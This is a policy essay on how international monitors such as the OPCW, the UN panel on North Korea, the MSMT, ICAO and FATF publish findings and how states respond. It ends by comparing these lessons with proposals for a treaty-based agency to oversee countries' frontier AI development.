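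The OPCW could have avoided some of this trouble by publishing the toxicologists' doubts and Henderson's calculations in 2019, along with its reasons for disagreeing. Its findings would have looked less clear-cut, but the leaks would have revealed much less.

### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW in. Arias visited Damascus the following February, and inspectors began returning in March. Syria had declared 26 sites linked to chemical weapons, and the Secretariat has information about more than 100 others. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 of these and received dozens of boxes of documents.

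That month the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. In June the new government amended Syria's declaration to add weapons and facilities that Assad's government had hidden. The amendment confirmed what the Secretariat had reported for over a decade, that the original declaration was neither accurate nor complete. It does not show who carried out any particular attack, but it makes the old government's denials even harder to believe.

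Some difficulties remain despite Syria's cooperation. Fighting in the region forced the OPCW's staff to leave Syria in March 2026, and they resumed visits only after security improved in the spring. Syria's army is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Syria's UN ambassador has complained that Israeli attacks interrupted the search and endangered its teams, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

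On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete everything the Council demanded in 2020 first. Syria had not done so, and 19 of the 26 issues with its declaration were still open. The Council could restore the rights anyway because the Conference had decided in November 2025 to let it take "any progress made" into account. The text of that decision, the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), also states that it sets no precedent.

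Relaxing the condition was sensible. The new government had inherited the programme, and keeping the penalty until inspectors had searched 100 sites would have punished it for its predecessor's secrecy. The decision was also political, and the member governments could make it because the Secretariat controls neither the penalty nor its removal. The Secretariat could keep reporting that 19 issues were unresolved while the governments voted to reward Syria.

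In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. The first missile was destroyed in November, Shatta (2026) reported in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* for Syria's state news agency. Syria was also preparing the first court hearing for suspects linked to the programme, according to CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

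### The accusations against Russia

Russia, whose Security Council veto protected Syria, can also veto action against itself, and it now faces accusations of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. In May 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, and had also used tear gas as a weapon. It imposed sanctions on several Russian military bodies and companies. Russia denies the accusations and makes similar ones against Ukraine.

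Wasil writes that Russia "lost its seat on the OPCW" over this. Russia lost only its seat on the Executive Council, when it failed to win re-election in November 2023. The American determination came six months later, so it cannot have been the cause. Russia is still a member of the OPCW, which has no power to expel it, and still votes in the Conference.

At Ukraine's request, the OPCW has sent teams to help examine evidence. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, it confirmed that samples from near the front line contained CS, a common tear gas. Police may use CS against rioters, but the Convention bans it as a method of warfare. The reports did not identify who had used it or confirm the more serious charge about chloropicrin.

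The OPCW could go further. The Secretariat's standing duty to name perpetrators covers only Syria, but under the 2018 decision Ukraine can ask the Director-General for help in identifying whoever attacked it. If the Secretariat identified Russia, the Conference could suspend Russia's voting rights by a two-thirds majority, as it did with Syria, and no state could veto the decision. A member could also demand a challenge inspection of a suspected Russian arsenal, but Russia would still have to let the inspectors in.

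## North Korea: a monitoring panel ended by a veto

In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored UN sanctions against North Korea, a little over six years after ending the Syria investigation. The sanctions stayed in force (Lederer, Associated Press, 2024), but the UN no longer had experts to investigate who was breaking them.

### From the first finding to sanctions

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once. The inspectors' samples did not fit that account, so the agency asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea kept nuclear waste. North Korea refused. It said the sites were military and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

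On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board found it non-compliant on 1 April. China opposed stronger action, so the Security Council only called on North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for new power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, but North Korea never let them finish checking its original declaration.

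The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea cut the agency's seals, expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the treaty as of 11 January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave one day, arguing that it had served the rest in 1993 before suspending its first withdrawal. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, neither the treaty's parties nor the Security Council issued an agreed statement on the matter.

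The Board reported the case to the Council again in February 2003, and in April the Council expressed its "concern". It did not impose sanctions until 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon.

### The Panel of Experts

A committee of Council members, the 1718 Committee, oversaw the sanctions but at first had no investigators of its own. In June 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, the Council added a Panel of Experts through resolution 1874. The UN Secretary-General appointed its members, who numbered eight by 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. They came from the five permanent members, Japan, South Korea and one other country. Having a Russian and a Chinese expert on the panel made its findings harder to dismiss as the work of North Korea's enemies.

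According to the United Nations, the Panel gathered and analysed information from governments, UN bodies and others about breaches of the sanctions, and recommended ways to make the sanctions work better. It had no right to enter a country. Resolution 1874 only urged states to cooperate, so the experts relied on answers to their letters, public sources such as satellite images, and invitations to visit. Eleven states later formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the Panel's work. According to the MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), the Panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024.

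The Council had created the Panel for one year, and each extension needed a new resolution. The Council's expert panels normally have time limits, which give members a chance to review the panels' work. But the sanctions on North Korea had no end date. Russia or China could therefore close the Panel by vetoing its renewal, but repealing the sanctions would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. For 14 years, the Council renewed the Panel unanimously.

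### The vote of 28 March 2024

The Panel's final report, dated 7 March 2024, covered its investigation of arms transfers from North Korea to Russia, which was fighting in Ukraine. Such transfers would breach an embargo that Russia had voted for. Russia cast its veto weeks after the Panel disclosed this investigation (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN’s N.Korea sanctions*).

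The Panel's supporters had tried to win Russia's consent with an American draft that would have made the Panel's midterm report confidential, leaving one public report a year instead of two. But according to South Korea's ambassador, quoted in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, Russia asked for a one-year limit on all the sanctions in exchange for renewing the Panel. If the Council had agreed, Russia could have ended the sanctions a year later by vetoing their renewal.

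Thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia voted against. Russia's ambassador argued that the sanctions had not achieved their aims or encouraged dialogue, and that they placed a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans. He also called the Panel biased and said it spent its time on newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs.

The American, British and South Korean ambassadors said Russia wanted to hide its own arms purchases. That explanation fits the timing better than Russia's complaints about the sanctions and the Panel's analysis, since Russia had supported every earlier renewal and stopped once the Panel began to report on Russia. The complaints about the sanctions deserve consideration, because China made similar ones and North Korea kept building weapons under them. But closing the Panel did not ease the sanctions, and poor analysis would have been a reason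 to reform the Panel.

The Panel's mandate ran until 30 April, and that month three of its experts travelled to Ukraine to examine a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January. According to press reports that the MSMT cites, they identified it as a North Korean Hwasong-11, transferred in breach of the embargo. Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that traces weapons, also examined the debris and concluded that North Korea had made the missile. That August it documented four more, including one with parts marked "113", which may stand for 2024 in North Korea's calendar.

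The 1718 Committee still exists. It amended an entry on its sanctions list on 13 November 2026, according to *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026), a post on Mr. Sanctions, a blog that reproduces UN notices. But the committee has no experts to investigate new cases.

### The debate in the General Assembly

Russia's veto did lead to a debate in the General Assembly. Since April 2022, a standing rule has required the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any Security Council veto. Japan's ambassador reminded the Council of this straight after the vote, and the Assembly discussed the Panel in April 2024.

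The rule makes a veto more embarrassing, because the state that cast it hears from countries with no seat on the Council. The rule also lets that state speak first. The Assembly cannot overturn the veto, extend the mandate of a Council panel, impose binding sanctions, or make the state change its vote.

The UN General Assembly can still recommend action and set up its own investigators. In December 2016 it created the UN body that prepares cases on crimes in Syria. Russia opposed this but could not veto it. The Assembly could in principle have created a new panel on North Korea in the same way. Such a panel would have depended on voluntary cooperation, as the old one did.

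### A replacement outside the UN

Eleven governments announced the MSMT in October 2024, and its steering committee first met in Washington in February 2025, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025). The table compares the MSMT with the Panel.

| | Panel of Experts | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Founded by | Security Council resolution, 2009 | Joint statement of 11 governments, 2024 |
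| Members | Eight experts, including one Russian and one Chinese | The United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and five European states (Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands) |
| Evidence | Replies from governments, public sources, visits by invitation | Mainly its members' own information and public sources |
| Reports | 20 in 14 years | Three by September 2026, each on one subject |
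| How it could end | One veto at the yearly renewal | Its members stop supporting it |

The MSMT's first report, in May 2025, went further on Russia than the Panel had been able to. It stated that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles, up to nine million rounds of ammunition and over 11,000 soldiers in 2024. Both governments had confirmed the troop deployment in April 2025.

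The ammunition figure is harder to check. The report attributes it to "an MSMT participating state" but does not name the state or say how that state arrived at the number. The Open Source Centre, a research group that uses public information, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds over a longer period, from August 2023 to March 2025. Its estimate covers only two calibres, which may explain part of the difference. A government's secret intelligence may well be better than anything the Panel could obtain, but readers cannot check it.

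The second report, in October 2025, covered hacking and North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. It estimated that North Korea stole at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency in the first nine months of 2025, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber operations and notes that it also draws on private companies' intelligence.

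The third, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working abroad in at least 17 countries, nearly all of them in China and Russia. UN members should have sent such workers home by 2019. The upper figure is almost three times the lower one, so the estimate is less precise than it looks. The MSMT notified 35 countries before publication and gave them a chance to respond, which is a sensible safeguard for a monitor whose members all come from one side of the dispute.

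Some of the governments it contacted have acted. After the second report, Argentina froze assets and investigated a woman suspected of laundering the workers' earnings, and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger (Greig, 2026, *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*). Despite that headline, the report did not come from the UN. Laos replied that 19 of the North Koreans named had left by 2025, but denied that several of the companies existed.

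North Korea calls the MSMT a "ghost group", according to Hou (2026), in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*. North Korea would probably reject any monitor that exposed its evasion, so its criticism reveals little about the team's quality, and the doubts of other states matter more. Some Security Council members appear to feel that the MSMT lacks the authority of a body mandated by the Council, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The *Forecast* suggests admitting more countries and explaining more about how the team works. The MSMT's own members seem to consider it second best. In Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), they urge the Council to restore the Panel as it was.

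The replacement is also much closer to enforcement than the Panel was. In October 2026 the United States, Australia and the European Union imposed new sanctions that "build on" the MSMT's reports, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (2026). The EU's list included the Russian property developer Samolet, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown* (2026). The United States and Australia now help collect the evidence and publish the findings, and they also impose penalties. Russia's veto ended a panel that included a Russian expert and left the monitoring to governments that had already taken sides.

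### A monitor with no expiry date

The IAEA has outlasted the panel in the North Korean case because it does not need the Security Council's permission to exist. It has its own founding treaty and budget, and its mandate has no expiry date, so Russia cannot stop its reports with a veto. In April 2026 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported that North Korea had probably built another enrichment plant, and he put the country's arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads.

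This is a strong reason to found an AI agency on its own treaty. If the Security Council created the agency and had to renew it each year, the United States or China could close it after one unwelcome report, or demand weaker rules in exchange for keeping it open. Under a separate treaty, a government that wanted to close the agency would have to persuade other members. It could still try to deprive the agency of money or staff, as opponents of attribution tried to do at the OPCW and as the United States did to the WTO's appeals body. The treaty would therefore also need rules that prevent any single state from blocking budgets or appointments.

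But a permanent monitor can lose access. No IAEA inspector has worked in North Korea since April 2009, so Grossi's estimates are based on what the agency can learn from outside the country. The inspectors' earlier stays, during the freeze of 1994 to 2002 and again from 2007, depended on political deals that North Korea could abandon.

North Korea's safeguards agreement was to last only while the country remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Introductory Note* (2009), by a law professor at the University of Alabama, explains that leaving the treaty therefore ended the agreement. Resolution 1874 tried unsuccessfully to undo this by ordering North Korea to observe the terms of both.

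An AI treaty could make leaving slower and harder by requiring a year's notice, keeping inspections going during that year, and obliging a departing state to accept continued checks on any chips it had bought as a member. A state could still physically keep inspectors out, but it would find it harder to present this as lawful.

Withdrawal removes only one country from the system, whereas Russia's veto ended the Panel's work on breaches everywhere, including in countries that had been cooperating. But withdrawal could do more damage to an AI agency than it did to the IAEA. North Korea was a small part of what the IAEA monitored. If the United States or China left an AI treaty, the agency would keep its staff and budget but could no longer monitor many of the data centres it was created to watch.

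## Aviation safety and money laundering: published findings that states and markets act on

In aviation safety and anti-money laundering, international bodies publish findings about individual countries, but most of the penalties come from governments and banks. A government can bar another country's airlines from its airports, and a bank can refuse to handle money from a country it considers risky. Neither needs the UN Security Council's approval, so a permanent member cannot veto these penalties.

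### How ICAO audits a country

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. It sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each government enforces them. The auditors ask whether the national aviation authority has adequate laws and trained inspectors, and whether it uses them to supervise pilots, airlines and airports. They do not assess airlines directly. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. By January 2025, ICAO had audited 187 countries.

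A "significant safety concern" is more urgent than a low score. ICAO raises one when a government lets an airline or other licence holder keep operating below the minimum requirements, which puts international flights at immediate risk. ICAO sends the technical details to every member state. If the government does not fix the problem quickly, ICAO also puts a red flag next to the country's name on its public website.

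Countries accept this publicity in advance, in a memorandum they sign with ICAO. By mid-2008 all of them had agreed to let ICAO post their audit results, although some results were only a one-page chart (AeroSafety World, 2008). They must also answer ICAO's written requests for information, and ICAO can treat a late or incomplete answer as a finding. A rule like that would have helped the IAEA in Syria, where the government's silence kept the case open for years.

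ICAO also audits airport security, but it keeps those results confidential because they could help an attacker. An AI agency would similarly need to keep some findings confidential, since a report on how a data centre protects its models could help someone steal them.

An ICAO spokesman, quoted by Airways, said red flags were not a punishment and that each country decides for itself how to use the information. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 aviation treaty, requires states to recognize each other's aircraft and crew certificates only if the certificates meet ICAO's minimum standards. A government that turns away an unsafe airline is therefore using a right it already has under the treaty, and doesn't need to rely on the contested law of countermeasures.

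The United States and the European Union also make their own assessments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign aviation authorities against ICAO's standards. Airlines from a country in its lower group, Category 2, may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones. The EU can ban a single airline or every airline that a country has certified. According to the European Commission's *Aviation* (2015), the EU's committee of national experts consults ICAO and FAA findings as well as European inspections, and had made every decision unanimously up to December 2015.

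### Thailand from 2015 to 2025

ICAO's auditors visited Thailand in January 2015 and made 572 findings, including 33 significant safety concerns, according to *ICAO Effective Implementation Score of Thailand increased to 65.07% after ICVM* (Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, 2019). Thai officials later admitted that the industry had grown too fast for regulators to keep up, according to *Thailand's aviation sector gets downgrade from FAA* (CBS News, 2015).

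The penalties began before the public knew of the findings. ICAO told other governments in March, and by the 27th Japan had blocked new flights from Thailand. Thai AirAsia X, NokScoot and Asia Atlantic Airlines had to cancel flights, though existing services continued, according to The Jakarta Post's *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety bans new flights* (2015). Foreign regulators also inspected Thai Airways, the national carrier, more often, the airline said in a statement that appears in ch-aviation's *ICAO officially institutes an SSC against Thailand*. (The airline dated ICAO's first notice to 13 February, while a South Korean official gave 20 March.)

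Thailand missed its deadline for corrections, and ICAO gave it a red flag on 18 June. Two days earlier, the transport minister had suggested that ICAO had agreed not to publish anything. The Phuket News reported that Thailand was one of only 13 countries with a red flag.

In December the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2. This cost Thai airlines little at first, because Thai Airways had ended its last American route in October (ch-aviation, *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2*). A European ban would have been far worse, since European routes brought in a third of Thai Airways' revenue (Payload Asia, 2015). On 10 December the European Commission announced that it would not ban any Thai airline for now but might do so later if passengers' safety required it.

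By then Thailand had split up its old aviation department and created the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), with regulatory powers of its own. Experts from a subsidiary of Britain's aviation regulator helped it reassess every airline that flew abroad, and Japan and France helped train its staff. From 1 September 2017, airlines without a new certificate had to stop international flights. Nine had qualified by that date, according to CAAT's *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017). ICAO sent a team later that month to check the corrections and removed the flag on 6 October, nearly 28 months after raising it.

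| Date | Thailand's ICAO score | ICAO red flag | US rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 34.20% | Raised in June 2015 | Category 1, until December 2015 |
| September 2017 | 41.46% | Lifted the next month | Category 2 |
| May 2019 | 65.07% | None | Category 2 |
| January 2022 | 61.60% | None | Category 2 |
| September 2025 | 88.03% | None | Category 1, since April 2025 |

The flag and the score measure different things. ICAO removed the flag while 463 of the 572 findings were still open, because Thailand had dealt with those that posed an immediate risk. Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025) explains that the score's drop in January 2022 came from a change in ICAO's questions. Small movements in a country's score therefore do not necessarily reflect a change in its safety oversight.

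The American restriction lasted seven and a half years longer than the red flag. The FAA's new review, begun in November 2024, still produced 36 findings for Thailand to correct, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). Thailand may also have felt less urgency about a market its airlines had already left. Under the lower rating, Thai airlines could not start flights to the United States or sell seats there through new partnerships, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). Category 2 had never stopped American airlines from flying to Bangkok, though CAAT (2025) presented United Airlines' return there in October 2025 as a sign of confidence after the upgrade.

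It's harder to say how much safer Thai aviation became. Before the 2025 audit, the regulator acted as a safety regulator should when it suspended Nok Air's international flights after a series of engine shutdowns, hard landings and other incidents, as The Nation's *CAAT suspends international flights for Nok Air* reports. But Thailand (2026) credits its high score partly to mock interviews, a command centre for auditors' requests and a folder of evidence for every question, so some of the improvement from 61.60% to 88.03% may reflect better preparation for the audit. AI companies would probably learn to prepare for inspections in the same way.

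### Russia's re-registered aircraft

ICAO has also flagged Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were leasing hundreds of aircraft from foreign companies. Most were registered in Bermuda, a British territory, whose regulator suspended their safety certificates once sanctions took effect. Russia then ordered its airlines to register the aircraft in Russia as well. The Chicago Convention does not allow an aircraft to have two valid registrations, because regulators have to know which country is responsible for its safety.

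ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022) describes the steps that followed. On 28 March ICAO asked Russia to show that the aircraft had left their old registers. Russia provided no evidence of this, and its airlines kept flying some of the aircraft abroad. On 26 May a committee in ICAO's audit programme gave Russia until 15 June to resolve the problem, and on that day the committee raised a significant safety concern. A week later the ICAO Council, which has 36 member states and no veto, decided by majority that Russia had broken the Convention.

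The finding came 12 weeks after the decree. The IAEA's Board took more than three years in each disputed case since North Korea's. The committee did not have to wait for governments to vote, but the facts were also unusually easy to establish. Russia had published its decree, Ireland and Bermuda had published lists of the aircraft, and anyone could follow the flights on a tracking website. An unlawful AI training run would leave much less public evidence.

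Russia still objected in 2025. Its paper to ICAO's Assembly, *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025), called the flag political. It noted that ICAO had not visited Russia before raising the flag, that the country had scored 80.69% in its last full audit, and that most Russian aircraft have only one registration. The last complaint has some merit, because the flag on ICAO's website covered Russian airworthiness in general and did not explain the narrower problem. But the audit score dates from 2015, so it does not cover aircraft re-registered in 2022, and ICAO could read the published decree without visiting Russia.

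The motives were mixed. The Council had condemned the invasion before it discussed the registrations, and 19 of its members brought the formal complaint. But the significant safety concern came from the audit programme and was based on a technical breach that Russia could have corrected.

The FAA had downgraded Russia on 21 April (FAA, 2022), and the EU had banned 21 Russian airlines because of the re-registrations (FlightGlobal). These measures changed little at first, because sanctions had already closed American and European airspace to Russian airlines. The airlines' remaining foreign routes mattered more, and dual registration hindered international flights. By January 2025, they had removed 365 aircraft from Bermuda's register, leaving about 300 on it, according to Meduza's *Russian airlines resolve dual registration issue for over 300 aircraft* (2025).

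So Russia corrected part of the breach, but by keeping the planes rather than returning them. Russian buyers began settling with foreign owners in 2023. The red flag probably drew more attention to the problem, but foreign regulators already knew which certificates Bermuda had suspended, and the owners' legal claims also gave the buyers a strong reason to settle.

### How a country gets onto the FATF lists

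The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets 40 standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, and regional bodies apply its standards to more than 200 countries and territories. Officials from other countries evaluate each country. They check whether its laws match the standards, then visit to judge whether the laws work in practice, for instance whether prosecutors win convictions for money laundering.

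Poor results can put a country on FATF's list. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, one trigger was a low rating on at least 20 of the 40 standards. A country that met a trigger normally had a year to improve before FATF decided whether to list it. In the current round, FATF is concentrating on its own members, rich countries, and countries with large financial sectors. It will review the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, because earlier rounds put many small and poor countries on the list.

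FATF has two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix their weaknesses by agreed deadlines and report on their progress. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, and in October 2025 it consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF tells its members to apply extra checks to business with blacklisted countries, and calls for stronger countermeasures against North Korea and Iran. It does not demand extra checks on grey-listed countries, but the EU generally adds them to its own high-risk list, which obliges European banks to make those checks. Banks elsewhere may ask more questions or drop customers whose business no longer justifies the extra work.

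FATF's members decide on listings by consensus, but in practice this does not give each member a veto. In February 2018 China and Saudi Arabia reportedly dropped their objections to grey-listing Pakistan. Only Turkey remained opposed, and it could not stop the listing. Pakistan joined the list that June and stayed on it for more than four years. Like Iran at the IAEA in 2006, Pakistan had lost the support of its protectors. Unlike in Iran's case, banks could respond to the listing without any further vote.

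South Africa left the grey list by the usual route. Its evaluation, published in 2021, gave it low ratings on 20 standards. FATF grey-listed it in February 2023 with 22 tasks to complete. In June 2025 FATF judged that South Africa had substantially completed them and sent a team to confirm that the reforms were in place and likely to last. It removed the country in October, after 32 months. FATF decided on the listing, which formally triggered the penalty, and also judged the reforms, so banks did not have to work out for themselves when South Africa had done enough.

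### What a listing costs

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated how much foreign money a country loses when FATF grey-lists it. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Grey-listed countries often have other problems that would deter investors anyway, so they used a machine-learning method to choose which of many economic and political variables to control for.

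One study found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In separate estimates, direct investment, such as factories and company purchases, fell by 3.0% of GDP, and purchases of shares and bonds fell by 2.9%. For an economy of $100 billion, the average fall in capital inflows would mean $7.6 billion less foreign money coming in.

That is a surprisingly large effect for a list that comes with no formal request for banks to act. The method can adjust only for measured conditions. If investors were leaving because of a corruption scandal or political crisis that was missing from the data, the estimate would wrongly attribute some of their departure to the list.

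Other research gives reason for caution, although the most relevant studies came before the IMF paper and measured different things. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, used records from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages. It found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments but sent as many as before, and it found little evidence of effects on trade. In 2017, Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro cast doubt on whether blacklisting had driven international banks away. In 2022, the research firm Intellidex forecast that grey-listing would cost South Africa between less than 1% and 3% of GDP, depending on how the government responded.

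A listing, then, probably costs most countries something, but the 7.6% of GDP estimate is too uncertain to use as a forecast for any one of them. Even a modest loss can move a government if the required reforms are easy to make. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing, especially those with closer ties to global markets. But passing a law is easier than enforcing it, so her result is better evidence of what governments put on paper than of how much money terrorists received.

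### Do states need help or penalties?

Abram and Antonia Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually intend to keep their treaties. Governments negotiate the terms to suit their interests, and once officials have built their routines around a treaty, reconsidering it every time takes effort. States also feel an obligation to keep their word. The Chayeses attributed most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time that reforms take. They recommended transparency, help, and procedures for settling disputes over what a treaty requires. They considered sanctions costly, hard to organize and rarely effective.

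Thailand fits much of this account. Its regulators could not keep up with a growing industry, and the remedy was a new authority with foreign training. But Thailand also faced lost routes, a public red flag and a possible European ban. If its officials had needed only advice, their minister would have had little reason to hope that ICAO would keep the findings off its website. The pressure may have persuaded the government to pay for reforms that the foreign experts then made possible. Because the pressure and the help came together, it is unclear whether either would have worked alone.

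George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to the Chayeses in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that most states comply with most treaties most of the time, but argued that this may be because most treaties require little. They defined a treaty's "depth" as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs no penalties because hardly any state wants to break it. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so they must expect a larger loss to be deterred.

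A simplified calculation shows why a monitor-only body still depends on some penalty for cheating. Suppose a state would gain 10 units from cheating and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it. The state must expect to lose at least 20 units if caught, or it gains on average by cheating. If inspectors caught every violation, the necessary loss would still be 10. Better monitoring can therefore reduce the penalty an agreement needs, but can't replace it when a state has a real reason to cheat. The penalty could be a damaged reputation or lost business rather than a formal sanction.

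Russia's conduct supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument. Russia understood the rule and could have followed it, but its transport minister told parliament that without the leased aircraft "Russia would remain without aviation". ICAO's reminders achieved nothing against a gain of that size. Airlines started to correct the registrations when they wanted to fly abroad and the owners were demanding payment.

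Aviation safety is otherwise a fairly easy case for the Chayeses' argument, because a government that neglects it puts its own passengers at risk. Money laundering rules are deeper for some countries. A financial centre has more to lose by complying, since it may profit from secretive clients while the victims of their crimes live elsewhere. Limits on frontier AI could be deeper still. A government that thought another training run would give it a lasting military or economic lead might accept a bad score and even some lost trade to get it.

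### When publishing a rating is enough

Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons have studied whether a public grade can itself change what governments do. Their *Politics by Number* (2015) examined the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which has sorted countries into tiers since 2001. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime after receiving a poor grade. Their *The Power of Global Performance Indicators* (2019) described several ways this can happen. Local campaigners can use a bad grade against their government, officials may be embarrassed in front of foreign colleagues, and investors or donors may take their money elsewhere.

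The trafficking report's effects may not come from publicity alone, since American law allows the government to withhold some aid from countries in the lowest tier. Presidents often waive the restriction, but a government that receives a warning cannot be sure they will. Some of the effect may also come from the fact that the United States does the grading, using its own criteria. An AI agency's reports would not automatically have the same weight.

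Ratings with consequences also give governments a reason to interfere with them. Rush Doshi, Kelley and Simmons found that countries changed their business regulations in response to the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking. The Bank discontinued the ranking in September 2021, after outside lawyers found that staff had altered data to improve China's position in one edition and Saudi Arabia's in another. The lawyers concluded that pressure from senior managers had led to the change for China, at a time when the Bank wanted Chinese support for a capital increase. The Bank imposed no penalty for a low rank, but investors and governments cared about the ranking enough to create the pressure that a monitor is supposed to avoid by staying out of enforcement.

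### Who ends up on the lists

Most of the countries under these penalties are not powerful. In June 2026 the EU banned 154 airlines (Suleiman 2026, *These are all the carriers banned from flying in Europe*), 126 of them from 16 countries with weak national oversight (Le360, *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns*). In 2015 the group of countries included Afghanistan, Liberia, Nepal and Sierra Leone, along with a few larger economies such as Indonesia and Kazakhstan.

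Some of this reflects real differences in safety, because rich countries can afford more inspectors. ICAO audits rich countries too. It audited the FAA while the agency was under criticism for its oversight of Boeing, and raised no significant safety concern, according to The Air Current. A clean result for a powerful country isn't by itself evidence of favouritism.

FATF's treatment of the United States is harder to defend. In 2016 evaluators gave the country the lowest possible rating on the standard for identifying who really owns a company. Its other ratings were good enough to keep it off the grey list, so leaving it off followed FATF's rules, but anonymous American companies can hide money from anywhere in the world. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from it. Russia was on FATF's first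 blacklist from 2000 to 2002, before it became a member. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but did not put the country back on a list, despite Ukraine's request.

How much pressure a published finding puts on a country depends as much on its reliance on other countries' markets as on its size. Airlines from Kyrgyzstan came off the EU's list in June 2026, after about 20 years of efforts to improve the country's oversight, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Thailand, which had far more foreign passengers to lose, got its red flag removed in little more than two years. Blacklisting has little effect on North Korea because other countries had already cut off its banks.

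This is a problem for proposals to certify countries' AI regulation and restrict trade with those that fail. Northland imports its chips, so it would have a lot to lose if its suppliers acted on a bad report. The United States designs most of the leading chips and has many of the largest customers, so other countries would hurt themselves by refusing to trade with it. China wants more foreign chips, but American export controls already restrict the best ones, so its government would have less to fear from a bad report unless the agreement offered to relax those controls in return for compliance.

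## AI proposals and whom they let punish

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) details a scheme to certify countries' AI regulation, with trade bans as the penalty. The scheme borrows from aviation safety and efforts against money laundering. Other proposals would leave punishment to the Security Council, let individual governments use force, or build the penalty into AI chips.

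### Certification backed by trade bans

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge whether each country has adequate AI laws and enforces them. It would normally leave inspecting companies to national regulators, who would license large training runs (above 10^24 operations, for example), the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but its own government would still impose any fines.

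The plan keeps foreign inspectors out of the leading AI companies because they might learn how those companies train their models. It covers only civilian AI, since Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take much longer.

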